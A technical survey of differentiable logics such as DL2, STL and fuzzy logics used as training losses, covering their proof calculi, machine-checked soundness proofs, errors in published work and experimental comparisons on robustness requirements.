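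Affeldt and colleagues require at least a residuated lattice, shadow-lifting and a sound calculus to bring together the algebraic, machine-learning and proof-theoretic traditions. They conclude that product logic and DL2, the only two logics with all three, "bear promise". In 2024 they had prioritised shadow-lifting and soundness against Boolean truth, which made STL a candidate too. The new criteria exclude STL because it lacks a residuated lattice. They also omit soundness against Boolean truth, which neither product logic nor DL2 satisfies for every formula with the new connectives.

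Product logic and DL2, the two remaining candidates, share most of their algebraic properties, so the choice between them depends on where they differ. Product logic has a negation, but it is flat and gives no gradient. DL2 has no negation, and Affeldt and colleagues suggest it for specification languages that avoid negation and whose users accept that p and p ⊙ p are different statements.

They also consider logics with a parameter and write that STL and STL∞ between them cover every property in the table. However, neither has a negation of the form x ⇒ ⊥, which is one of the table's columns. Training also uses only one value of the parameter ν at a time, so no loss function has both sets of properties. They find Capucci's logic more promising. Its softness parameter p plays a similar role to ν, and its harmonic sum is associative and rewards partial progress, so it is not idempotent. For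 example, with p = 1, two conjuncts of value 1 combine to 0.5.

### Sequents and hypersequents

An algebra describes the values of formulas, while a proof calculus derives statements by fixed rules, without computing values. These statements are sequents, written Q ⊢ P, where Q is a list of assumptions and P is a list of conclusions.

A derivation starts from sequents that need no justification, such as A ⊢ A. Logical rules introduce connectives. For example, one such rule infers A ⊙ B ⊢ P from A, B ⊢ P. Structural rules change the lists. Weakening adds an assumption that the proof does not need, contraction merges two copies of an assumption into one, and exchange reorders the list.

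In a differentiable logic, a sequent is a statement about values. For DL2, Q ⊢ P holds if the sum of the values in Q is at most the sum of the values in P, where an empty list counts as 0. Weakening is sound because adding a value of 0 or below to the left side cannot raise the sum. Contraction is unsound because ⊙ is not idempotent, so the calculus omits it. For example, A, A ⊢ A ⊙ A always holds, but merging the assumptions gives A ⊢ A ⊙ A, which for A = −1 would require −1 ≤ −2.

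If the calculus derives A ⊢ B, then B's value is at least A's, so B's loss is at most A's. For example, if training reduces A's loss on an input to 0.01, B's loss on that input is at most 0.01. The rules treat comparisons as indivisible units, so they can relate one specification to another but cannot prove that a particular network satisfies either.

Truth values lie on a line, so for any A and B, at least one of A ⊢ B and B ⊢ A holds. Ordinary sequents cannot express this, because which one holds depends on the values, and so neither is derivable. A hypersequent is a list of sequents, separated by bars, that holds when at least one of them holds, so the property can be written as A ⊢ B ∣ B ⊢ A.

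### Rules for DL2, and a short derivation

Affeldt and colleagues propose a calculus of this kind for DL2. These are some of its rules, with the right rule for ⊙ in its simplest form. Each rule also applies within a longer hypersequent, leaving the other members unchanged.

| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | nothing | A ⊢ A |
| Empty | nothing | ⊢ |
| Weakening | Q ⊢ P | Q, R ⊢ P |
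| ⊙ on the left | Q, A, B ⊢ P | Q, A ⊙ B ⊢ P |
| ⊙ on the right | Q₁ ⊢ A, and Q₂ ⊢ B | Q₁, Q₂ ⊢ A ⊙ B |
| ∨ on the right | Q ⊢ A, P ∣ Q ⊢ B, P | Q ⊢ A ∨ B, P |
| ⇒ on the right | Q ⊢ P, and Q, A ⊢ B, P | Q ⊢ A ⇒ B, P |
| Communication | Q₁, R₁ ⊢ P, and Q₂, R₂ ⊢ S | Q₁, Q₂ ⊢ P ∣ R₁, R₂ ⊢ S |

The communication rule lets two sequents exchange assumptions, and is the one that uses the ordering of the values. External weakening adds new sequents to a hypersequent.

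The rules suffice to derive prelinearity, the formula (A ⇒ B) ∨ (B ⇒ A), which expresses that any two truth values are comparable:

1. The initial rule gives A ⊢ A and B ⊢ B.
2. Communication swaps their assumptions and gives A ⊢ B ∣ B ⊢ A.
3. The rule for ⇒ on the right turns the second member into ⊢ B ⇒ A. It also needs A ⊢ B ∣ ⊢, which follows from the empty sequent by external weakening.
4. The same rule turns the first member into ⊢ A ⇒ B. The result is ⊢ A ⇒ B ∣ ⊢ B ⇒ A.
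5. The rule for ∨ on the right combines the two into ⊢ (A ⇒ B) ∨ (B ⇒ A).

A conclusion proved without assumptions must have the value 0, so this formula is always fully true in DL2. For example, if A = −1 and B = −3, the two implications have the values −2 and 0, and their maximum is 0.

### The soundness theorems

A hypersequent calculus is sound if at least one member of every derivable hypersequent holds under the logic's semantics. Affeldt and colleagues prove soundness in Rocq for calculi for DL2 and STL∞, and for existing calculi for Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logic. Metcalfe, Olivetti and Gabbay had already proved it on paper for the three fuzzy logics.

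The proof is by induction on the derivation and checks that each rule's conclusion is true whenever its premises are. For the rule that introduces ⇒ on the right in DL2, let Q and P be the sums of the left and right lists. The premises are then Q ≤ P and Q + A ≤ B + P. Together they give Q ≤ P + min(0, B − A), and min(0, B − A) is the value of A ⇒ B, so the conclusion is true.

In the communication rule, the premises mean that Q₁ + R₁ ≤ P and Q₂ + R₂ ≤ S. If Q₂ ≤ R₁, replacing R₁ with Q₂ in the first inequality gives Q₁ + Q₂ ≤ P. If R₁ < Q₂, replacing Q₂ with R₁ in the second gives R₁ + R₂ ≤ S. In either case, one of the two new sequents holds.

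One rule of the Łukasiewicz calculus, the split rule, fails this test under the printed definition, which joins the formulas on each side with ⊙. The rule goes from A, B ⊢ C, D to A ⊢ C ∣ B ⊢ D. If A and B are 0.5 and C and D are 0.4, both A ⊙ B and C ⊙ D are 0, so the premise holds, but both new sequents require 0.5 ≤ 0.4, which is false. Leaving out the step that replaces negative results with 0 when evaluating a list fixes this. The sides of the premise are then 0 and −0.2, so the premise fails and the example is no longer a counterexample. The theorem itself still holds, because replacing negative results with 0 afterwards cannot reverse an inequality.

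In Rocq, each calculus is an inductive type with one constructor per rule, and a sequent is a pair of lists. Lists have better library support than unordered collections, which would have made the exchange rules unnecessary. DL2 has the easiest of these proofs because its ⊙ is a sum. For product logic, some inequalities were too complex for the automatic solver, so intermediate steps had to be proved by hand.

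Each established fuzzy calculus has rules for only a few connectives. Affeldt and colleagues derive rules for the others, except ⊕ in product logic, which cannot be expressed using the remaining connectives. Deriving the rules connects the longer calculi to the short ones, which are known to be complete, meaning that everything valid can be derived in them.

### The calculus for STL∞, and why finite ν resists one

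STL∞ takes the minimum of the assumptions and the maximum of the conclusions, like Gödel logic, and borrows most of Gödel logic's rules. Since its "and" is idempotent, contraction is sound. The right rule for implication needs only one premise, deriving Q ⊢ A ⇒ B from Q, A ⊢ B.

The calculus for STL∞ has no rules for negation because the standard ones are unsound. They would make A, ¬A ⊢ B derivable for every B, but in STL∞ a contradiction can have a finite negative value and B a lower one. For example, if A has value 1, then ¬A has value −1, and the minimum of the two is −1, which is higher than the value of a B at −5. Affeldt and colleagues leave sound rules for this negation, or a different negation, to future work.

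They propose no calculus for finite ν because STL conjunction is not associative. Suppose ν = 1 and a list of assumptions stands for a single STL conjunction of all its members. If A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3 and D has the value 1.5, the sequent A, B, C ⊢ D holds because the left side is 1.42. Joining A and B with "and" raises the left side to 1.62, and the sequent fails. The basic left rule for conjunction is therefore unsound.

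Weakening would fail even with a fixed grouping. The conjunction of 1 and 2 is 1.27, which exceeds 1, so "A and B" does not entail A. Any average that exceeds its lowest input has this problem, and STL's conjunction must exceed its lowest input to be both idempotent and shadow-lifting.

Affeldt and colleagues suggest looking at non-associative logics such as the non-associative Lambek calculus, which keeps track of how assumptions are grouped. But that calculus also relies on a residuation law, which requires that raising one conjunct never lowers the conjunction. In STL, raising one conjunct can lower the conjunction when the other conjunct is false, as in the earlier example with −1, so a calculus for STL would have to do without residuation as well as associativity.

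### Yager logic and completeness

The table lists a calculus for Yager logic as unknown. Affeldt and colleagues suggest it may not have one because, they say, prelinearity fails in it. Their calculation for two formulas worth 0.5 uses the implication "(not A) or B" instead of Yager's residuated implication. Their expression for exponent 2 also gives 0.71, not the printed 0.86. The residuated implication from 0.5 to 0.5 is 1, so prelinearity holds. It holds in every logic here whose values are totally ordered and whose implication from x to z is fully true whenever x ≤ z.

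*The Logic of Differentiable Logics* notes that Yager logic is isomorphic to Łukasiewicz logic, which holds for most connectives. The function 1 − (1 − x)^p, where p is Yager's exponent, preserves order and turns Yager's ⊙ and ⇒ into those of Łukasiewicz logic. For example, when p = 2, it sends 0.5 to 0.75, and the Łukasiewicz conjunction of 0.75 with itself is 0.5. Yager's conjunction of 0.5 with itself is about 0.29, which the function also sends to 0.5. A sequent only compares values, so the Łukasiewicz rules for ⊙ and ⇒ are also sound for Yager logic. The function does not turn the paper's printed ⊕ into the Łukasiewicz one, for the same reason that the printed ⊕ is not dual to ⊙.

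Completeness remains open for the new calculi. Affeldt and colleagues instead check that the calculi for DL2 and STL∞ satisfy "weak completeness", meaning that each can derive the relevant axioms among R1 to R9. They present this as a necessary condition, since a calculus that cannot derive one of these axioms is incomplete. The condition is weak because none of the nine axioms contains implication, so a calculus with no rules for ⇒ could satisfy it.

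A stronger test for DL2 would be the formula (A ⇒ (A ⊙ B)) ⇒ B. The inner implication always has the same value as B, since it subtracts A from A + B, so the whole formula is always 0. In Boolean logic, the formula is false when A and B are both false. A complete calculus for DL2 would therefore have to prove a formula that is not provable in classical logic.

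## Errors found in published work, and what remains unchecked

Affeldt and colleagues report three errors found during the Coq work. Two were in the 2023 paper by Ślusarz and colleagues. It stated as a theorem that Yager logic is sound, which is false, and it based its comparison rule for fuzzy logics on an unproved assumption. That assumption was also false, which made several printed theorems false. The third error was a gap in Varnai and Dimarogonas's proof of a theorem about STL, though the theorem itself is true.

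### Yager logic, declared sound by analogy

In the June 2023 conference proceedings, Ślusarz and colleagues prove that Gödel logic is sound and then extend the result to every other fuzzy logic except Łukasiewicz, "with proofs following the same scheme". Their table of properties lists both Yager and Łukasiewicz logic as sound, although the text a few pages earlier excludes Łukasiewicz. Affeldt and colleagues explain that many of the proofs were analogous, which made it easy to overlook the rare case where the analogy failed.

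Setting Yager's exponent p to 1 would have exposed the error, because this gives Łukasiewicz logic, the only exception the paper had listed. A later revision lists both logics as exceptions and gives this reason. It also removes the false remark that the proof for Łukasiewicz logic would work without negation or without implication.

The correction itself argues by analogy from p = 1. The failure there doesn't show that Yager logic fails at p = 2, especially since the logic approaches Gödel logic, which is sound, as p grows. Proving the failure at p = 2 requires a separate counterexample, such as (3 ≤ 2) ∨ (3 ≤ 2). Affeldt and colleagues gave the same incomplete reason in 2024, although their conclusion is correct.

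The proceedings refer readers to an online appendix for the proofs. One version of the appendix attempts to prove soundness for Łukasiewicz logic without implication. If the conjunction of two formulas has the value 0, their values a and b satisfy a + b ≤ 1. The proof infers that at least one of them must be 0 or 1, which is false when a = b = 0.5. The proof also has no case for "or".

### A comparison rule that left the range

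The 2024 comparison rule R replaces negative results with 0. The rule in the 2023 proceedings lacks this step. The value of x ≤ y is

1 − max((x − y)/(x + y), 0),

and the value of x == y is 1 − |(x − y)/(x + y)|. For two positive numbers this works. For 5 ≤ −3, the ratio is 8/2 = 4 and the value is 1 − 4 = −3.

The type soundness theorem in the 2023 paper claims that the values stay in range, but with this comparison rule the theorem is false for all four fuzzy logics. Affeldt and colleagues say the paper offered no proof that the values stay in range because the scaling had seemed obviously correct, which makes the mistake sound like an omission rather than a false claim.

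The soundness of product logic fails with it. The false comparison 3 ≤ −1 has the ratio 4/2 = 2 and therefore the value −1. Product logic multiplies the values of conjuncts, so

(3 ≤ −1) ∧ (3 ≤ −1) has the value (−1) · (−1) = 1,

which means "completely true". The appendix's proof for product logic reasons that 1 is the top value, so a product of 1 requires both factors to be 1. This step is valid only for numbers between 0 and 1.

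Negative numbers also cause the problem already seen with −2 ≤ −5, because they can reverse the sign of the ratio. For instance, the false comparison −3 ≤ −5 has the value 1. Even Gödel logic, whose soundness proof is the model for the others, is therefore unsound with the rule as printed in 2023. The comparison 3 ≤ −3 has no value, because the ratio's denominator is 0.

These inputs occur in the paper's own robustness formula, which requires each difference d to satisfy −a ≤ d and d ≤ a, so the first comparison always has a negative number on the left. For an unchanged pixel, d is 0, and with a = 0.1 the comparison −0.1 ≤ 0 has the ratio (−0.1)/(−0.1) = 1 and the value 0. In Gödel logic, the statement that an image lies within 0.1 of itself is then completely false. A network that always returns the same output is perfectly robust, but the conclusion of its robustness formula also has the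 value 0.

The rule fails on 61 of the 121 comparisons x ≤ y in which x and y are whole numbers from −5 to 5. It divides by zero in 11 of them, gives a value below 0 in 20, scores 25 false comparisons as 1, and scores 5 true ones as 0. None of the failures occur when both numbers are positive.

### Two different repairs

Affeldt and colleagues kept the ratio but clipped negative results to 0 and treated x = −y as a separate case. The revision of the 2023 paper instead replaces the ratio in its main figure with the hyperbolic tangent. The table shows what the three rules give for false comparisons.

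| False comparison | Ratio, 2023 proceedings | Clipped ratio, 2024 | Hyperbolic tangent, revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ≤ 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.036 |
| 1 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 3 ≤ −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 5 ≤ −3 | −3 | 0 | 0.0000002 |
| 3 ≤ −3 | undefined | 0 | 0.00001 |

Both repairs keep these values in range, but each has a defect. With the clipped ratio, x ≤ 0 has the value 1 − x/x = 0 for every positive x. A requirement that an output be at most 0 is therefore completely false whether the output is 0.001 or 1,000, and its gradient is zero. Rewriting a comparison changes its value, since 6 ≤ 5 has the value 0.909 but 6 − 5 ≤ 0 has the value 0. A proof that all values lie between 0 and 1 cannot reveal either defect, because 0 is a permitted value.

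The hyperbolic tangent depends only on the difference between the two numbers, so it has neither defect. But it never reaches 1, so no false comparison x ≤ y is completely false, and its negation is never completely true. With the clipped ratio, some negations, such as ¬(5 ≤ −3), have the value 1.

The revision's text does not match its new figure. It still gives the value of ¬(5 ≤ 3), its example of incompleteness, as 0.25, which comes from the old ratio. The new rule in the figure gives about 0.964. The example still shows incompleteness, because the formula is provable and its value is below 1.

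### A true theorem with an incomplete proof

The error about STL is the mildest of the three. Varnai and Dimarogonas correctly claimed that their conjunction has shadow-lifting, and Ślusarz and colleagues cited the claim in their 2023 table without proving it again. Affeldt and colleagues then supplied a limit missing from the original proof, but they misidentified the case it had left out, and their printed lemma has the wrong sign condition. The missing limit would not have caused any user of STL to train on a wrong loss, whereas the comparison rule changes the loss itself.

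In 2023 Ślusarz and colleagues wrote that Varnai and Dimarogonas's proof that no conjunction can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once "fails within LDL", and left the matter to future work. Later papers vary between calling the claim "proven" and "conjectured". Coq did not detect this inconsistency because the claim appears only in the papers' prose.

### Wrong definitions that pass the check

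A proof assistant cannot check whether a definition expresses what its author meant, so the theorems have to serve as the test, and a soundness theorem is a weak test. Suppose someone writes the comparison x ≤ y as 1 − tanh|x − y|, using the absolute difference instead of the signed one. The true comparison 3 ≤ 5 then has the value 0.036, the same as the false comparison 5 ≤ 3, because the formula now expresses equality.

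Gödel logic would still be provably sound under this rule. The rule gives 1 only when x = y, and then x ≤ y is true. It never gives 0, so the other half of the theorem holds trivially for comparisons, and the induction over the connectives is unchanged. Coq would therefore accept the proof even though the rule penalises a network for satisfying its requirement by a wide margin. Trying to prove that every true comparison has the value 1 would expose the mistake, as would evaluating 3 ≤ 5.

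Definitions outside the formalisation have had even less scrutiny. The 2023 paper requires scale-invariance "for any real α ≤ 0", where α multiplies the conjuncts. The inequality is reversed. With α = −1 and conjuncts worth 1 and 2, the STL conjunction with ν = 1 is 1.27, so the definition requires the conjunction of −1 and −2 to be −1.27, but it is −1.70. The Gödel conjunction, which is the minimum, fails too, since −min(1, 2) is −1 but min(−1, −2) is −2. The paper's table lists both STL and Gödel logic as scale-invariant, which is right for positive α.

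Affeldt and colleagues did not report this error, and their formalisation could not have exposed it because it omits scale-invariance. It covers five of the eight properties in the 2023 table; the other two it omits are weak smoothness and whether "for every" commutes with "and". The 2023 theorems about provability in LJ are also proved only on paper.

Leaving out quantifiers and, in 2024, implication had the same effect. The integral that should define "for every image" lacks a division, and the printed DL2 translation of robustness does not negate the premise. Both errors are as easy to demonstrate as the one about 5 ≤ −3, and both are in parts of the language that the 2024 core dropped. The lack of other reported errors is therefore weak evidence that the unformalised parts are correct.

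### From real numbers to a training program

Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of digits, which is why the long product-logic disjunctions and DL2 products in earlier examples rounded to "true". Rounding can also change the result of a single comparison. The statement 0.1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3 is true, but in 64-bit arithmetic the sum is slightly above 0.3, so DL2 gives the statement a value of about −6 × 10^(−17), which means false. The theorem that a DL2 value is 0 exactly when the formula is true therefore does not hold for the computed value.

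Rounding can also remove a gradient. Neural networks commonly train in 32-bit arithmetic, where the hyperbolic tangent of any number above about 9 rounds to 1. If an output that must be at most 5 is 20, the exact value of the comparison under the revised rule is tiny but positive, with a nonzero slope. A program that computes the slope as 1 − tanh² gets exactly 0, so the requirement stops influencing the weights. Rounding also gives a violation of 0.00000001 the value 1, so the program treats a false comparison as completely true.

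Errors can also enter through a compiler such as Vehicle's. In the DL2 "or", for example, the sign in front of the product depends on the number of disjuncts. Suppose a compiler merges nested disjunctions into one list but keeps the minus sign that is right for two disjuncts. Three violated disjuncts worth −1, −2 and −3 have the product −6, which is the correct value, but the extra minus sign turns it into 6. Training on this loss would reward larger violations. The Coq theorem would still be true, because it is about the correct formula.

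Affeldt and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They expect that compilers for specification languages will eventually need certification and offer their formalisation as a step towards it. They cite Casadio and colleagues, who found in 2022 that translating a property into a training objective by hand or naively produces major discrepancies. A certified compiler would still pass its output to a machine-learning library that computes the gradients, and that library would need its own guarantee.

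The proofs also do not cover the network, so they do not establish that training will succeed or that a trained network meets its requirement on all inputs. Other projects address networks directly, such as Brucker and Stell's verification of classifiers in the proof assistant Isabelle. A full guarantee would have to connect such work to the logic, the compiler and the arithmetic.

### Whether the errors needed a proof assistant

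Affeldt and colleagues conclude that theories about AI are difficult to understand, let alone verify, without mechanised support. The publication history is some evidence for this, since the five authors, the conference's referees and four readers whom Ślusarz and colleagues thank for comments on early versions all missed the errors. One of those readers, Emile van Krieken, works on fuzzy operators as loss functions.

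However, these errors were simple. A few lines of ordinary code would run the 121 comparisons above and find the range error at once, and a program that evaluates small random formulas would soon find a false formula that counts as true in Yager logic. A Coq development of more than 4,000 lines is a lot of work for finding mistakes of this kind.

Machine-checked proofs cover formulas of every size, whereas no finite set of tests can establish that Gödel logic is sound or that STL's slope at equal conjuncts is exactly 1/(M + 1). The 2024 table of properties has 36 entries, one for each combination of six logics and six properties. When filling in such a table, it is tempting to reason by analogy, as happened with the false claim about Yager logic.

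The range error also shows a weakness of testing. The scaling seemed obviously right, so there was no reason to try it on negative numbers, but the Coq proofs required examining it. Running a quick numerical test of every definition before proving the general theorems would have caught the known errors earlier and with less effort. It would also have caught errors that the formalisation missed, such as the reversed sign in scale-invariance.

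## Whether the proved properties predict training results

Soundness and shadow-lifting are properties of a loss function. Experiments are needed to tell whether a network trained on that loss satisfies its requirement more often, and there have been few. So far, neither the sound logics nor the shadow-lifting ones have had a clear advantage, and the ranking of the logics changes from one set-up to the next.

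### The 2023 robustness experiment

Ślusarz and colleagues implemented LDL as an extension of Vehicle, which compiled their robustness formula into a loss function in Python. They combined this loss with cross-entropy to train a two-layer network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They varied the relative weight of the two losses and measured the network's accuracy and how well it satisfied the constraint.

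The paper presents the results in a single plot, without giving numbers in the text or ranking the logics. It concludes only that the trends broadly match earlier work, describes the tests as preliminary, and leaves a thorough study for later.

The main weakness is that inputs were sampled at random instead of searching for bad ones. A network can break a requirement near almost every image and still satisfy it at most random points. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, measured this on MNIST, with ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.1. In a network trained on cross-entropy alone, the requirement held at 79.41% of random points near the test images, but at only 0.02% of the points found by a targeted search. For that network, a DL2 loss computed at random points would be zero about four times in five, leaving little for training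 to correct.

### Robustness as a single comparison

Flinkow and colleagues built their study around such a search. For each training image, they look for the worst nearby point with Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically, and compute the logic loss there. They weight the two losses with GradNorm, which trains the weights so that neither loss's gradient becomes much larger than the other's.

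They trained convolutional networks for 50 epochs (passes through the data) and reported three scores on test images. Prediction accuracy is the share of images classified correctly. Constraint accuracy is the share of random nearby points that satisfy the requirement, and constraint security is the share of points found by the search that satisfy it. The results for robustness with δ = 0.1 were as follows.

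| Dataset | Loss | Prediction accuracy | Constraint accuracy | Constraint security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | Cross-entropy only | 99.17% | 79.41% | 0.02% |
| | With DL2 | 92.97% | 99.44% | 80.82% |
| | With fuzzy logic | 91.02% | 100.00% | 93.47% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), ε = 0.2 | Cross-entropy only | 89.79% | 55.81% | 0.02% |
| | With DL2 | 79.22% | 99.66% | 58.14% |
| | With fuzzy logic | 75.23% | 99.55% | 86.89% |

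The fuzzy logics differ only in their connectives, and this requirement uses no connectives because it is a single comparison, "the largest change in any output is at most δ". One row can therefore represent all of them, and the theorems about "and" cannot explain why fuzzy logic performed better than DL2.

The shape of the comparison rule might predict training results. If an output moves by d, and d is above the limit of 0.1, the DL2 loss is d − 0.1, which has a constant slope of 1. The fuzzy loss is (d − 0.1)/(d + 0.1). Its slope is 5 just above the limit and about 0.17 at d = 1, so it pushes hardest on the smallest violations. GradNorm can rescale a loss but cannot change this shape. The extra security also came with a drop in prediction accuracy of about 2 points on MNIST and 4 on Fashion-MNIST.

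### Three rankings on traffic signs

A requirement on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark introduces conjunction. It resembles the DL2 constraint about "people". The network must give each group of related signs, such as speed limits, a total probability of at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. There are six groups, so the formula is a conjunction of six disjunctions.

The same team had tested versions of this requirement twice before, in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) and on a 2024 poster by Flinkow and colleagues. The 2023 version checked only unperturbed images, the poster allowed large perturbations (ε = 0.6), and the extended study allowed small ones (ε = 16/255). Each cell below gives prediction accuracy and then the share of tested inputs that satisfy the requirement, both in per cent. "Sound" refers to the 2024 theorems about Boolean truth.

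| Logic | Sound | Shadow-lifting | 2023 study | 2024 poster | Extended study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | | | 89.93 / 49.97 | 56.73 / 22.15 | 98.66 / 63.61 |
| DL2 | yes | yes | 88.16 / 77.25 | 31.92 / 84.12 | 98.27 / 88.61 |
| Product | yes | yes | 86.52 / 77.56 | 28.00 / 79.76 | 98.27 / 92.77 |
| Gödel | yes | no | 88.38 / 74.20 | 34.76 / 99.39 | 98.32 / 93.58 |
| Łukasiewicz | no | no | 85.26 / 78.43 | 34.13 / 74.54 | 98.05 / 94.21 |
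| Yager | no | no | 87.47 / 76.47 | 33.44 / 90.06 | 98.23 / 93.08 |

Every logic beat the baseline on the requirement. The logics can be compared with each other by multiplying the two scores, which is also how the team chose which epoch to report. By that measure, DL2 and product logic, the two with shadow-lifting, came first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in the extended study. On the poster, Gödel logic came first by a clear margin and product logic came last. The poster concludes that operators with good theoretical properties, such as shadow-lifting, are "not necessarily the best choice in practice".

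Soundness does not predict training results any better. The 2023 study could not test it because all the fuzzy logics there used product logic's "or", which ensures that a value of 1 means this requirement holds, whichever "and" joins the groups. In the extended study, each logic has its own "or", and the unsound Łukasiewicz logic ranked first.

Its unsoundness affects this formula. If a group has a total probability of 0.9, it violates the requirement that the total be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. The study's printed comparison rule gives "at most 0.02" the value 0.043 and "at least 0.98" the value 0.957. These add up to slightly more than 1, so the Łukasiewicz "or" counts the requirement as completely true. The same happens for every total between about 0.90 and 0.98. Cross-entropy probably hides the defect, since it keeps raising the probability of the correct sign towards 1 regardless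 of the logic loss.

A similar explanation may apply to shadow-lifting. If a network splits its probability evenly between two groups, each of the two disjunctions has the Łukasiewicz value 0.75 and the whole conjunction has a value of about 0.51, where its slope is 1. The conjunction becomes flat when the split is among three groups, but a network that classifies 98% of signs correctly seldom spreads its probability that widely. Shadow-lifting also assumes that one conjunct can rise while the others stay fixed, which is impossible here because the probabilities add up to 1, so raising one group's total lowers another's.

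Flinkow and colleagues also calculated a property they call consistency, the average value of a classically valid formula over all truth values of its parts. For example, "P or not P" averages 1 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0.75 in Gödel logic. Over 22 such formulas, Łukasiewicz logic had the highest average (0.93) and Gödel logic the lowest (0.60). These averages match Łukasiewicz logic coming first in the extended study, but not Gödel logic coming second there or first on the poster.

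### Implications that hold for the wrong reason

A network can satisfy "if P then S" by making P false, and a constraint score counts this as a success. One requirement in the extended study, which uses MNIST, is that if the even digits have a high total probability, the even digits other than the correct one must still outweigh the odd digits by a set factor. The same applies with even and odd exchanged.

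The two premises should each be false about half the time. They were false 62.75% and 55.54% of the time for the baseline network, and 16.97% and 90.52% of the time after training with DL2. The network had shifted towards even digits and satisfied the second implication mostly by making its premise false. No soundness theorem rules this out, because an implication with a false premise is true.

The 2023 study by Flinkow and colleagues compared implications on requirements such as "if this may be a T-shirt, then 'shirt' is more likely than 'ankle boot'". On the CIFAR-10 photographs, DL2 raised constraint accuracy only from 48.65% to 52.21%, while the fuzzy implications reached between 72.94% and 90.74%. All the fuzzy runs used the same operator for "and", so their results differ because of the implication and the weight of the logic loss. On Fashion-MNIST, the Łukasiewicz implication raised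 constraint accuracy from 84.31% to 97.28% but lowered prediction accuracy from 77.55% to 64.64%.

The extended study also examines the slopes of each implication to see whether training can raise the conclusion when the premise is true and lower the premise when the conclusion is false. Only the older product-logic implication, 1 − a + a · b, meets both conditions. The result for DL2 is unreliable because the analysis writes "not x" as 1 − x, an operation that DL2 does not have.

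### Why the experiments cannot settle it

The loss weights are the best-documented problem. In 2023 Flinkow and colleagues tried 15 weights between 0 and 10 for each logic and kept the best. On CIFAR-10 the best weight was 0.4 for DL2 and 10 for one of the fuzzy implications. Accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with the weight, so testing more values could have changed the ranking of the logics. They warn that a poor choice of weight can put an operator they expect to do badly, such as the Gödel implication, ahead of those they expect to do best. GradNorm removes the need to search for weights, but it does so by keeping the gradients similar in size, which may not be the best balance for every logic.

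The extended study used learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 across its experiments and reports no separate learning-rate search for each logic. The slopes of these losses differ a lot, and a steep loss may need a different rate from a shallow one.

The adversarial search also depends on the logic. It looks for the point with the highest loss in the logic used for training, so the counterexamples differ between logics, and where the loss is flat, the search has no gradient to follow. If the search at test time uses the same loss, a flat region makes a network look more secure than it is. The definition of constraint security does not specify which loss guides the test search.

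The tables give one figure per logic, with no spread over repeated runs, and the team used test scores to choose which epoch to report from the last tenth of training. In the extended study, the four fuzzy logics differ by less than 1.5 points on traffic signs, so the differences could be due to chance. DL2 is further behind, but it has a different comparison rule as well as a different "and", so its lower score is not evidence against shadow-lifting.

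STL is missing from these comparisons, although it is both shadow-lifting and sound for formulas without negation. Affeldt and colleagues argue that such experiments cannot give a principled answer to how a logic should be designed. That is a fair criticism of the experiments so far, but the theorems have not predicted the experiments' results. A better test would use the same comparison rule and counterexamples for every logic, tune the weight and learning rate for each, and repeat every run several times.

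### What a verifier found

An adversarial search can miss counterexamples, so a later poster by Flinkow and colleagues adds Marabou, a program that can prove that a requirement holds at every point of a region. The requirement, again a single comparison, was that the correct digit's probability stays at or above a given value. They trained MNIST networks for ε = 0.4 and ran Marabou on 500 images, for at most 30 seconds each.

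| Loss | Constraint security | Verified, ε = 0.2 | Verified, ε = 0.3 | Verified, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 79.68% | 3 of 444 | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| With DL2 | 100% | 384 of 413 | 183 of 331 | 73 of 356 |
| With fuzzy logic | 100% | 368 of 397 | 157 of 301 | 27 of 293 |

The totals below 500 are presumably the images on which Marabou finished in time. If so, at ε = 0.4 it found violations for 283 images with the DL2 network and 266 with the fuzzy one. Both networks have a perfect security score. If that score also refers to ε = 0.4, the search missed nearly all of these violations.

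DL2 does better than fuzzy logic here at every radius, the reverse of the robustness results above. The two results do not contradict each other, because the requirement and the networks differ, but they show that a ranking by constraint security is weak evidence of which logic is better in general. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that this kind of training yields some formal guarantees but not strong ones. As a next step they suggest certified training, which minimises a proven upper bound on the loss over the whole region instead of the loss at one point.

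### Vehicle and the missing certificate

Vehicle, a typed language, uses a differentiable logic to derive the training loss from the same property that it passes to a verifier. Without such a tool, a user has to write the property twice, and the two versions may not match. CAISAR, a comparable language, connects to many verifiers but does not support training.

Some of the machine-checked results apply directly to the DL2 loss. The 2024 soundness theorem covers negation-free properties at a single input, ignoring rounding, and the algebraic laws determine how the compiler may rearrange conjuncts. Neither covers the "for every x" in a robustness specification. In 2026, Affeldt and colleagues left agreement with Boolean truth for future work, so the 2024 theorems are still the relevant ones for a user who wants the loss and the verifier to agree.

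The application section of the 2026 paper shows how such a compiler could use the formalisation. It applies the DL2 interpretation to the encoded robustness formula and computes the result in Rocq. The output is a formula over Rocq's real numbers, which someone would still have to translate into Python. Affeldt and colleagues did not train a network with it. For inputs inside the ε-region, the formula is the negative of the DL2 loss that Flinkow and colleagues used on MNIST, so their 80.82% result is the closest thing to a test of it.

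Neither the Rocq work nor the Agda formalisation of Vehicle provides a certified compiler, meaning one with a machine-checked proof that the Python loss it produces has the value the logic assigns. Affeldt and colleagues describe certification work under way on the verifier side. It makes sense to certify the verifier first, because a faulty verifier can approve a network that breaks its requirement. A faulty loss function wastes training time, but the verifier can still reject the resulting network.
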